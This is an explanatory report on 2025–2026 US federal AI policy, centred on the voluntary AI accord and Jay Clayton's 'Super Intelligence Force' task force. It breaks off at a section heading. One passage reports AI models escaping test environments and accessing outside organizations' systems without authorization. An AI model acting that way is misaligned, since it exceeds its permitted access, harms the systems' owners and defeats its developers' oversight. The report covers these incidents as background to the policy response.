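# The White House "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, October to December 2026

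## US federal AI policy before the task force, January 2025 to August 2026

President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on artificial intelligence, on October 4, 2026, and put Jay Clayton in charge. Clayton, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, has promised a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. In *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, Riley (2026) called him the administration's second "AI czar", an informal title for the person who coordinates AI policy for the president. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for artificial intelligence, whatever its capability, which Trump ordered agencies to adopt in late September.

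Before the task force, most of the administration's AI policy aimed to remove rules, first President Joe Biden's and then the states'. The main exception came in the summer of 2026, when the White House set up a voluntary scheme for testing how well AI models can hack.

### How a president can act on AI

Most of the tools a president has for acting on AI put no duty on a company.

A statute can impose obligations on private firms, with penalties for breaking them. But a president can only ask Congress to pass one, and Congress had not enacted binding AI safeguards by the autumn of 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to do so stalled that month, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

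An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote, and a later president can revoke it without one. It cannot give an agency powers over companies that Congress never granted. Trump's AI orders all include standard clauses that require agencies to carry out the orders "consistent with applicable law" and within the money Congress has provided. Under the same clauses, nobody gains a right to sue the government over the orders. An order can still affect companies indirectly if the agency that receives it already has power over them. For instance, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already enforces a statutory ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so a president can tell it to explain how that ban applies to AI.

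The accord that six AI and chip companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026 is a voluntary pledge. Companies could refuse to sign it, and the accord itself creates no legal penalty for breaking it.

A task force is a group of officials, sometimes with outside advisers, that can study a question, coordinate agencies and recommend action. Joining one gives members no legal powers beyond those of their own offices. For the Super Intelligence Force, Riley reported that recommendations would follow on how agencies can use their existing powers to respond better to security breaches.

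### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. It covered innovation and competition, privacy, discrimination by algorithms, disruption to jobs, and the government's own use of AI. It applied primarily to the government, not the private sector, according to the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

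Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The revocation did not by itself undo what agencies had done under the order, so in Executive Order 14179 of January 23, Trump directed senior White House advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under it (Federal Register 2025). Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action the advisers found to stand in the way of "America's global AI dominance", and to grant all exemptions the law allowed in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two of its memoranda to agencies to fit the new policy. Trump also asked the advisers for an action plan within 180 days.

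The plan appeared in July 2025. *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Dentons, gives its full title as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". Its priorities included faster innovation and more energy infrastructure. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes the plan as high-level strategy that focuses heavily on the executive branch. The plan set out work for agencies and placed no requirements on AI companies.

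### The attempt to override state AI laws

With Biden's order gone, the administration was most worried about state rules. Federal law can override, or "preempt", state law, most simply through a statute passed by Congress. At least twice in 2025, Congress tried unsuccessfully to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, in part by tying certain federal funds to their cooperation.

Trump then turned to an executive order. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed on December 11 as Executive Order 14365, the complaint is that companies face "50 different regulatory regimes". The order calls for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until Congress writes one, gives federal officials a series of jobs:

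- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department unit whose only work is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.
- The Commerce Department also had 90 days to make states with laws on that list ineligible for part of the remaining money in a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
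- The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission had to open a proceeding, within 90 days of the list's publication, on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The FTC chairman had 90 days to issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

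The order did not cancel any state laws. The administration still needed a court, an agency with the right statutory power, or Congress to do that. Trump therefore also asked for draft legislation to override state AI laws, but told the drafters to exempt state laws on child safety, most rules on data centers, and rules on the states' own purchase and use of AI.

The White House published the result on March 20, 2026. It contained 27 recommendations over four pages, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026), and relied on existing agencies for oversight. CSET stressed that it was a non-binding list addressed to Congress, with no instructions for the executive branch. The proposal would bar states from regulating AI development, penalizing developers for third parties' unlawful use of their models, or restricting the use of AI for anything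 that would be lawful without it.

That leaves open who would regulate development instead. CSET's analysts interpret the text as suggesting that the White House would prefer Congress to bar the states from regulating these areas without making federal rules of its own. They also found that the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, were not a major focus of the framework. It says only that the appropriate agencies should understand and plan for potential national security concerns from such models.

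Not all Republicans agreed. Two days earlier Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped stop the previous attempts to ban state laws, had released her own draft bill. It would override state laws only where they conflicted with the bill's protections, and would place a duty of care on AI developers.

The administration could act sooner in court. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which was due to take effect on June 30. PPC Land (2026) described this as the first time the federal government had directly joined litigation against a state AI law. Colorado's was also the only one Trump had singled out in the December order, but it is less clear whether the case came from the process that order set up. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the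 Commerce Department's list had been due by March 11, and the Justice Department did not respond when Axios asked whether the case was part of that work.

On May 2 Colorado legislators introduced a bill to delay the law to January 2027 and drop its mandatory bias audits, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). The lawsuit may have added pressure, though this was the state's third attempt to rewrite the law.

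Congress produced another preemption proposal, but it did not advance beyond a draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the early June proposal by House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### David Sacks and the czar's job

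The first AI czar was David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor whom Trump appointed Special Advisor for AI and Crypto in December 2024. Trump told Sacks and two other officials to lead the review of Biden-era policies and write the Action Plan. The December 2025 order required the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and the chairmen of the two commissions to consult Sacks. It also required him to draft the legislative proposal jointly with Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The executive orders gave Sacks access and influence but no legal power; the power to sue a state lay with the attorney general, and the power to withhold broadband money lay with the commerce secretary.

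Sacks had real influence. Bose reported for Reuters that he oversaw a loosening of Biden-era restrictions on shipping AI chips to China.

Sacks left on March 26, 2026, six days after the White House released the legislative framework. He left because he was a "special government employee", a part-time or temporary worker who may work no more than 130 days in any 12 months. The cap applies to days worked, not to the length of the appointment, so Sacks could still be in the job more than a year after Trump's announcement. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an administration official confirmed the departure. Sacks moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), an advisory committee of industry and academic experts, as co-chair with Kratsios.

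Nobody took over the title. The most senior AI specialist remaining in the White House was Sriram Krishnan, a policy adviser who had helped to shape the Action Plan. In early June, news came that he was leaving too. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he would leave at the end of the month and gave a new outside institution for AI policy as the reason. Kratsios stayed, and the security side of AI policy went to other offices. An order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump signed that June gave the main tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and did not mention the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto.

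### The Commerce Department's testing center

The government had a body that examined frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became CAISSI after the September renaming order. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces the center's testing process to the Biden administration, which modeled it on the AI safety institutes in Europe. The Trump administration kept the center but changed its instructions.

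CAISI tests AI models by agreement with the companies that make them and is not a regulator. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, as MeriTalk reported, and the center later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, companies give the center access to models before public release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can better see what the models can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. The concerns are mainly hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. By May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

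This was a lot of work for a very small office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center also lost two directors in 2026. One lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation for his departure. The head of NIST became acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

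### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

By then Trump had issued an executive order giving the security agencies the lead in one kind of testing. A May draft would have let the government examine a powerful model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other partners, while some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called it off, telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." He reportedly did so after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Sacks had left the czar's job almost two months earlier.

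Trump signed a narrower version on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which the director of the NSA would designate a model a "covered frontier model". They had the same deadline to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model in development counts as one, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

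Those 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which happens before public release. The government cannot require them. Under Trump's order, nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models, and the law firm Taft concluded in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that companies can still choose whether to participate.

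On August 3 the White House said the framework was final, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The announcement came only weeks after AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

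Some of this could reasonably be kept secret, since publishing a hacking test would show attackers what a model can do and help developers train models to pass it. The case for secrecy is weaker for the start date or for what a company agrees to when it joins. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, warned that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI while many of its details stayed confidential. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

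## September 2026: the accord with AI companies and the order renaming AI

The White House designed its testing framework to measure a model's hacking ability before its developer shares it with others. By September the administration faced a broader worry, that AI companies could not reliably control models during their own tests. On September 29, Trump and executives from six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and audits. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

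### The summer's incidents and the pressure to respond

By August 6, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed at least one incident in which their models got out of test environments, and Anthropic disclosed another in September. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

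These incidents happened during the companies' own testing, so a government check shortly before release, like the one the June order offered, may come too late to prevent them.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, covered his resignation in its newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Public attention to AI risk rose sharply that month.

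Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders on September 16 (ARI, 2026). They cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts", and asked for enforceable government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits of AI models. They also asked Congress to let states go further than federal law. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group.

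Some of the companies' leaders also wanted to slow down. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was among the most outspoken, while Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its CEO, Sam Altman, said on television the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

Midterm elections were also coming on November 3. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20. In it, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Many communities were also fighting new data centers, which was a problem for Republicans before the elections.

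Trump did not want to slow AI development. On the morning of September 29, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, two weeks after calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax." The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but Trump played down cooperation, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports both September 29 remarks. A voluntary accord let him respond to public concern without restricting the companies.

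### The stalled bills in the Senate

Only Congress could have created the binding standards that the ARI letter asked for, and senators had several proposals. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from a group of Senate negotiators. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

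Two senators tried to pass their own bills faster by "unanimous consent", which lets the Senate pass a bill without the usual debate and vote unless a senator objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, used the procedure for his AI Emergency Button Act, known as the "kill switch" bill. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported on September 17 that the attempt had failed.

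On September 29, the day of the White House meeting, Mark Warner of Virginia, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 in the same way. His office said that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection blocked this shortcut but did not defeat the bill, and Warner said he would keep pushing it.

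Cruz's reasons for blocking Warner's bill are less clear. He chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and was working on a separate AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that morning that the talks on that bill had stalled. Explaining the delay, Cruz told them he wanted to move forward but had no bipartisan agreement on the text. He was "frustrated" that the committee could not take up the bill until the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

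Warner expected Congress to stay away until after the election, so for at least five weeks new federal safeguards could come only from the administration or the companies.

### The four layers of controls and audits

Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on his social network, Truth Social. The accord is one page of text and one page of signatures. The text has its own title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which describes it almost clause by clause.

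The accord starts from the idea that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then sets out four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

**Internal controls.** During training and after deployment, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they are "aligned", which roughly means that they behave as their developers intend. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. Companies should also make sure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", the provision that most directly addresses the summer's incidents. But the controls need only be "robust", and the accord does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or hold back its release.

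The accord calls for the company to "empower" an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems, but it doesn't specify the team's powers. For instance, it is unclear whether the team could delay a release over the chief executive's objections. That could matter a lot. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

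Under the accord, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company finds the auditor itself. The accord does not specify who qualifies as independent, how much access the auditor gets, how often audits take place or whether anyone publishes the results. An auditor who applies only this test could pass a company whose controls work as designed but are too weak.

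An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. Independence from management may be hard at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can decide who sits on the board. The accord does not require the committee to report anything to the government.

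The design closely resembles how large public companies check their accounts. Managers run internal controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the company, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. But financial auditors follow detailed standards and answer to regulators, investors can read their opinions, and the law punishes false accounts. AI safety has no settled equivalent of accounting standards. The accord leaves the companies to develop them, and they agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices as models become more capable.

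It is also unclear how much of this was new. Rugaber and colleagues found that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had committed to them.

### Who signed, and who did not

Six executives signed alongside Trump:

| Company | Signatory |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, CEO |
| Google | Sundar Pichai, CEO |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, CEO |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, CEO |
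| OpenAI | Greg Brockman, president |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk, founder |

Altman did not sign for OpenAI. He was giving the keynote at the company's developer conference that day.

Nvidia is an odd fit for the accord, since its main business is selling the chips that other companies use to train their models. The accord's controls are for companies "training and deploying frontier models", and the text does not specify how those controls apply to a chipmaker.

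Amazon was only loosely represented at the meeting. In *Read the deal*, an earlier version of their story, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) name its founder, Jeff Bezos, among the executives who met Trump. No one signed for Amazon.

Microsoft did not sign either, although it had agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's center test its models. Neither the Associated Press nor Reuters named a Microsoft executive among those present, but their lists were incomplete, so one may have attended. House Speaker Mike Johnson took part in the meeting but did not sign.

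The accord's commitments cover only the companies that signed it, so another developer could train an equally capable model without any of the four layers.

### What holds the companies to the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is a fair description because breaking it carries no penalty and no agency is responsible for enforcing it. Mascellino confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump's signature does not change this, because the accord is not an executive order or a regulation. Whether the FTC could punish a company for breaking a public promise depends on the agency's existing powers.

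Accounts of the accord differ in how strongly they state its demands. webindia123 reports that companies are "required" to put the controls in place, while Mascellino writes that they "should". The wording makes little practical difference because, unlike with a statute, nobody can compel a company to comply.

The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that they were committed to the steps whether or not the law required them. They did not endorse a bill or say what would make legislation necessary, or when. The accord also set no deadlines for hiring an auditor or forming a board committee.

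The accord carries no legal penalty, so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation. That risk deters breaches only if outsiders can find out about them. Because the accord does not require companies to publish their audits, a company could neglect its controls for some time before customers or the public knew.

Trump told reporters that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber and colleagues. Reuters, in The Straits Times, reported more tentatively that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools and did not name any possible members. He did not explain whether the board could inspect a company or see its audits.

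It is unclear what became of the board. Trump also said that he would soon name an official to oversee the accord, after consulting the industry, and he did so on October 4, when he put Clayton in charge of the task force. The task force may have taken the board's place, though it is a different kind of body from a ten-person panel for policing AI companies, and it is not clear from Trump's remarks on September 29 that he had the task force in mind.

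### The dispute over self-policing

After the meeting, Trump endorsed the idea that the companies would police themselves, saying, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." He also compared the accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection".

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Jia pointed to the hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. For Jia, the crucial question is whether the leading labs' intentions match the interests of the American public.

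Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that good intentions would not be enough because competition drives AI developers to make unsafe decisions, and the American people suffer the consequences. A company that delays a model for safety reasons can lose customers to a rival, while much of the harm from releasing it too early falls on others. Pascal therefore wanted legal liability, regulation, and changes to how companies compete. The accord does not make companies pay for the harm they cause, and it does nothing to stop a less careful rival from getting ahead.

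Two weeks before the signing, the ARI letter had made a similar point about earlier voluntary commitments. The groups wrote that such commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

The industry's closeness to Trump may have made the critics more suspicious. People who run or invest in AI companies were among the biggest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political action committee, according to The Straits Times. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, together gave it $25 million that year.

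The accord's supporters saw the companies as taking on a duty that was rightly theirs. Sacks, who still advised Trump on AI after leaving his job as AI czar, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, and credited Trump's leadership. Zuckerberg stressed that there would be several layers of auditing and that boards would independently review the auditors' reports. Huang argued that safety was in the companies' own interest: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned."

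The accord also had some support from outside the industry. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it was meant to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety and security.

Amodei was more cautious than the other supporters. He signed the accord and said that by working with the president "we can win safely" (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026). But he called it only "a start" and told reporters that how to address AI's "very real risks" was "still under discussion". Sacks, in Basu's reading, treated the job as done.

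The summer's incidents give some support to both sides. The companies disclosed many of them voluntarily, which is some evidence that they can be open about their failures. But the reported treatment of safety warnings at OpenAI suggests that spotting a problem inside a company is not enough if its leaders can ignore the warning. The accord is meant to address this by involving outside auditors and the board. It could help, particularly by giving safety staff a written commitment to hold their managers to. But the critics are right that nothing in it forces a company to act on a bad audit.

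### The order replacing "artificial intelligence"

On the same day as the accord, Trump signed the renaming order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs the federal government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. Trump also called on Congress to write the new term into law.

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for an AI system that far surpasses humans across nearly all kinds of thinking. The government's term would apply both to a frontier model and to the chatbot on America.gov, a website the administration launched that day to help people use government services. So when an official document mentions "super intelligence", readers cannot infer that it concerns unusually powerful systems, or that the government thinks such systems already exist.

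The order binds agencies but changes only what they call the technology, not their powers over AI companies. A president cannot amend a statute by executive order, so laws that use the term "artificial intelligence" keep their wording unless Congress changes them. The order's most visible effects have been on the names of government bodies, including the Commerce Department's testing center and the task force that Trump announced five days later.

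## October 3 and 4, 2026: the announcement and the people named

The renaming order gave the task force its name, but Trump had already teased an "A.I. Force" on September 19, according to TMZ's *President Donald Trump Reveals Super Intelligence Force Staff* (2026). That was ten days before the accord and his remarks about a board to oversee the companies.

The AI czar job had been empty since Sacks left in March. On September 29, Trump told Axios that Clayton would be a good choice, as Curi (2026) reported in *Trump floats Jay Clayton as AI czar*. CBS News then reported in *Trump likely to pick Jay Clayton for AI czar, sources say*, citing anonymous people briefed on the matter, that the administration was discussing whether Clayton should stay on as Director of National Intelligence. He stayed on and now has both jobs.

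### Saturday: the Wall Street Journal's report

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 3, based on the task force's charter and an interview with Clayton. According to Reuters' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* (2026), the Journal reported that Trump had made Clayton the AI czar and that Clayton would lead a new White House panel with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

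The panel would also "determine the federal government's responsibility", according to the Journal's opening sentence, which Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quotes. The same sentence describes Clayton as "effectively" becoming the AI czar, a sensible qualification because no such office exists.

Clayton told the Journal that Trump had asked for a group to make sure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that Americans' interests come first. He added that "the risk of not being first is high."

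The 120-day deadline comes from Clayton, speaking on the record, which makes it much firmer than the anonymous reports earlier in the week. But it is only his account of his own group's schedule, and no known law or order would penalize the task force for missing it.

### Sunday: Trump's post

Trump announced the task force on Truth Social the next morning. AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026) treated the post as confirmation of Clayton's appointment and added little about what the task force would do.

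The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) gives the fullest account of the post. Trump wrote that the task force would coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in a technology that he said many people rank above the Industrial Revolution and the internet. He wrote that it would also protect Americans' interests and improve their lives, and he promised that it would consult groups ranging from religious organizations to AI companies.

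The deadline does not seem to have been in the post. The Associated Press does not mention it, and Riley attributes it to Clayton's interview with the Journal. Riley also credits the Journal, not Trump, with naming the cabinet members who would take part.

### Who is on the task force, and who leads it

Combining the Journal's list, as Reuters and Riley relay it, with Trump's announcement gives ten people:

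| Person | Main job | Role in the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Leader |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Vice chair |
| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer of the Pentagon | Vice chair |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civil service | Vice chair |
| JD Vance | Vice President | Member |
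| Pete Hegseth | Defense Secretary | Member |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury Secretary | Member |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Member, and receives the group's reports |
| David Sacks | Co-chair of PCAST, former AI czar | Outside adviser |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former Secretary of State | Outside adviser |

News outlets differed on who was in charge. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that Clayton and Ferguson "will head up" the group together. TMZ reports that Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor are all spearheading it, with Clayton as its czar. But Reuters and Riley both report that Clayton is in charge and the other three are vice chairs, and the Associated Press also describes Clayton as the leader. The first two accounts most likely simplified the structure that Reuters and Riley describe. There is no sign that Ferguson has more authority within the group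 than the other two vice chairs.

Unusually, Vance is an ordinary member of a group led by Clayton, who ranks far below him in the government, and Michael is a vice chair while Hegseth, his boss at the Pentagon, is only a member. The arrangement probably matters little in practice, because a seat on the task force does not change who gives orders to whom. If Clayton and Hegseth disagreed about what the Pentagon should do, Clayton could not overrule Hegseth and would have to take the matter to Trump.

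Neither Vance nor Bessent received a specific assignment that weekend. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists both as taking part. Bessent's place makes sense given the Treasury's role in the June order on AI and cybersecurity. The NSA, which also has a major role under that order, is part of Hegseth's department and one of the intelligence agencies Clayton coordinates.

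More surprisingly, the published lists include nobody from the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main and most experienced center for testing frontier models. They also omit Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and the attorney general, whose department is fighting state AI laws in court. The lists may be incomplete, and Clayton can consult these officials anyway. But judging by these names, the task force leans toward national security.

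On September 29, Trump had described a board of about ten people who would watch over the AI companies. The Journal lists ten members and advisers for the task force. This could be a coincidence, but the match makes it somewhat more likely that the board became the task force.

### Reporting to Trump and Wiles

The task force reports to Trump and Wiles. As chief of staff, Wiles runs the White House staff and has a large say in what reaches the president and when. She has no legal authority of her own over the agencies, but officials know she speaks for Trump.

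This means that if the task force concludes an agency should act, Clayton can take the proposal directly to the people who can order it, without first getting it through a department. But the group depends almost entirely on Trump's interest. Congress did not create it, so he could ignore its advice, change its members or close it without asking anyone.

Reuters describes Wiles as a member of the group, but she also receives its reports, so she would be judging work she had taken part in. This is not a serious problem for a group that advises the president. It would matter more if the task force were meant to give an independent view of the administration's AI policy, which it is poorly placed to do because so many of its members are senior Trump officials.

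All the government members have other full-time jobs. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, and Ferguson, Hegseth and Bessent each run an agency or department. Sacks worked mainly on AI and crypto as czar, but he faced a limit on days worked that Clayton does not.

Officials who already run agencies bring their own staff and powers, and an agency head who helped write a recommendation is more likely to carry it out. The risk is that nobody on the task force has AI as their main responsibility. Most of the work will probably fall to staff borrowed from the members' agencies, and nobody had named those people by October 4.

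### The legal basis

Neither Reuters nor the Associated Press mentioned an executive order or presidential memorandum creating the task force, or any budget or staff for it. The only founding documents known from the announcement are Trump's post and the charter. An order may still exist, because a president does not have to publish every memorandum. The week before, Trump had signed and published an executive order to change what agencies call AI, but he used a social media post to announce the group in charge of AI policy.

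Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* on October 15 that the task force had formally adopted the charter, so the version the Journal cited on October 3 was presumably still awaiting approval.

None of this makes the task force illegal. The Constitution allows a president to ask the heads of departments for written opinions, and presidents often form working groups of their own officials without signing anything. Such a group needs a legal basis only if it does more than study, coordinate and advise.

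An order could still have helped by requiring agencies to give the task force information, setting deadlines for them and making one of them pay for the work, as Trump's earlier AI orders did for their own tasks. Without one, Clayton has to rely on his colleagues' cooperation and the president's backing. But even with an order, the task force would have had no power to inspect an AI company or stop a release.

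The status of Sacks and Rice also has legal consequences. Federal law generally requires advisory committees with outside members to announce their meetings and open them to the public, as PCAST does. Committees made up only of federal officials are exempt. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court ruled that outsiders do not count as members unless they can vote on or veto the committee's decisions.

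Ruberry counts Sacks as a member of the task force, while Reuters and Riley call him an outside adviser. If Reuters and Riley are right, and neither Sacks nor Rice has a vote, the task force can probably meet in private. Outsiders would then have to rely on what Clayton chooses to publish.

### First reactions

Reuters and the Associated Press quoted only Clayton and Trump in their first stories, so the early coverage shows little about how Congress, the companies or safety groups reacted. Their wishes in the weeks before are clearer, and the task force gave most of them only part of what they had wanted.

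In September, Amodei argued for a coordinated slowdown because new models needed more time for proper evaluation, and Riley notes that Altman and Musk then backed the idea. Clayton, the incoming AI czar, had rejected it in a CNBC interview published on September 30, saying Americans should not see it as "a good strategy". A company could still slow down alone, as OpenAI did when it halted a rollout that week, but it would risk falling behind its rivals.

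Safety groups had asked for enforceable standards and mandatory audits, which the task force cannot impose. At most, they could reasonably hope that the task force's report would make the case for legislation.

Reuters reported that several lawmakers from both parties had also called for more action after researchers warned that people building AI believed it could kill humans within a decade. TMZ noted that Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had urged Trump to work with China's president, Xi Jinping. Trump had already ruled out working with Xi on governing AI.

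Cruz hoped his committee could take up an AI safety bill in the session after the November election, but the task force's report is not due until February 2027, when a new Congress will be in office. This gives senators who would rather wait a reason to do so, and any who want to act sooner will have to do it without the report.

Supporters of faster development had the most reason to be pleased. Trump had again resisted slowing down, Clayton emphasized being first, and Sacks kept a formal way to influence AI policy. The charter also warned against "overregulation", though it assigned the task force to plan for threats from AI too.

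## Why Trump chose the director of national intelligence

Clayton had been Director of National Intelligence (DNI) for only two months when Trump added AI to his duties. Before that he had been a corporate lawyer, a financial regulator and a prosecutor. Trump had nominated him as DNI during a dispute with Congress that had nothing to do with AI.

### Lawyer, regulator and prosecutor

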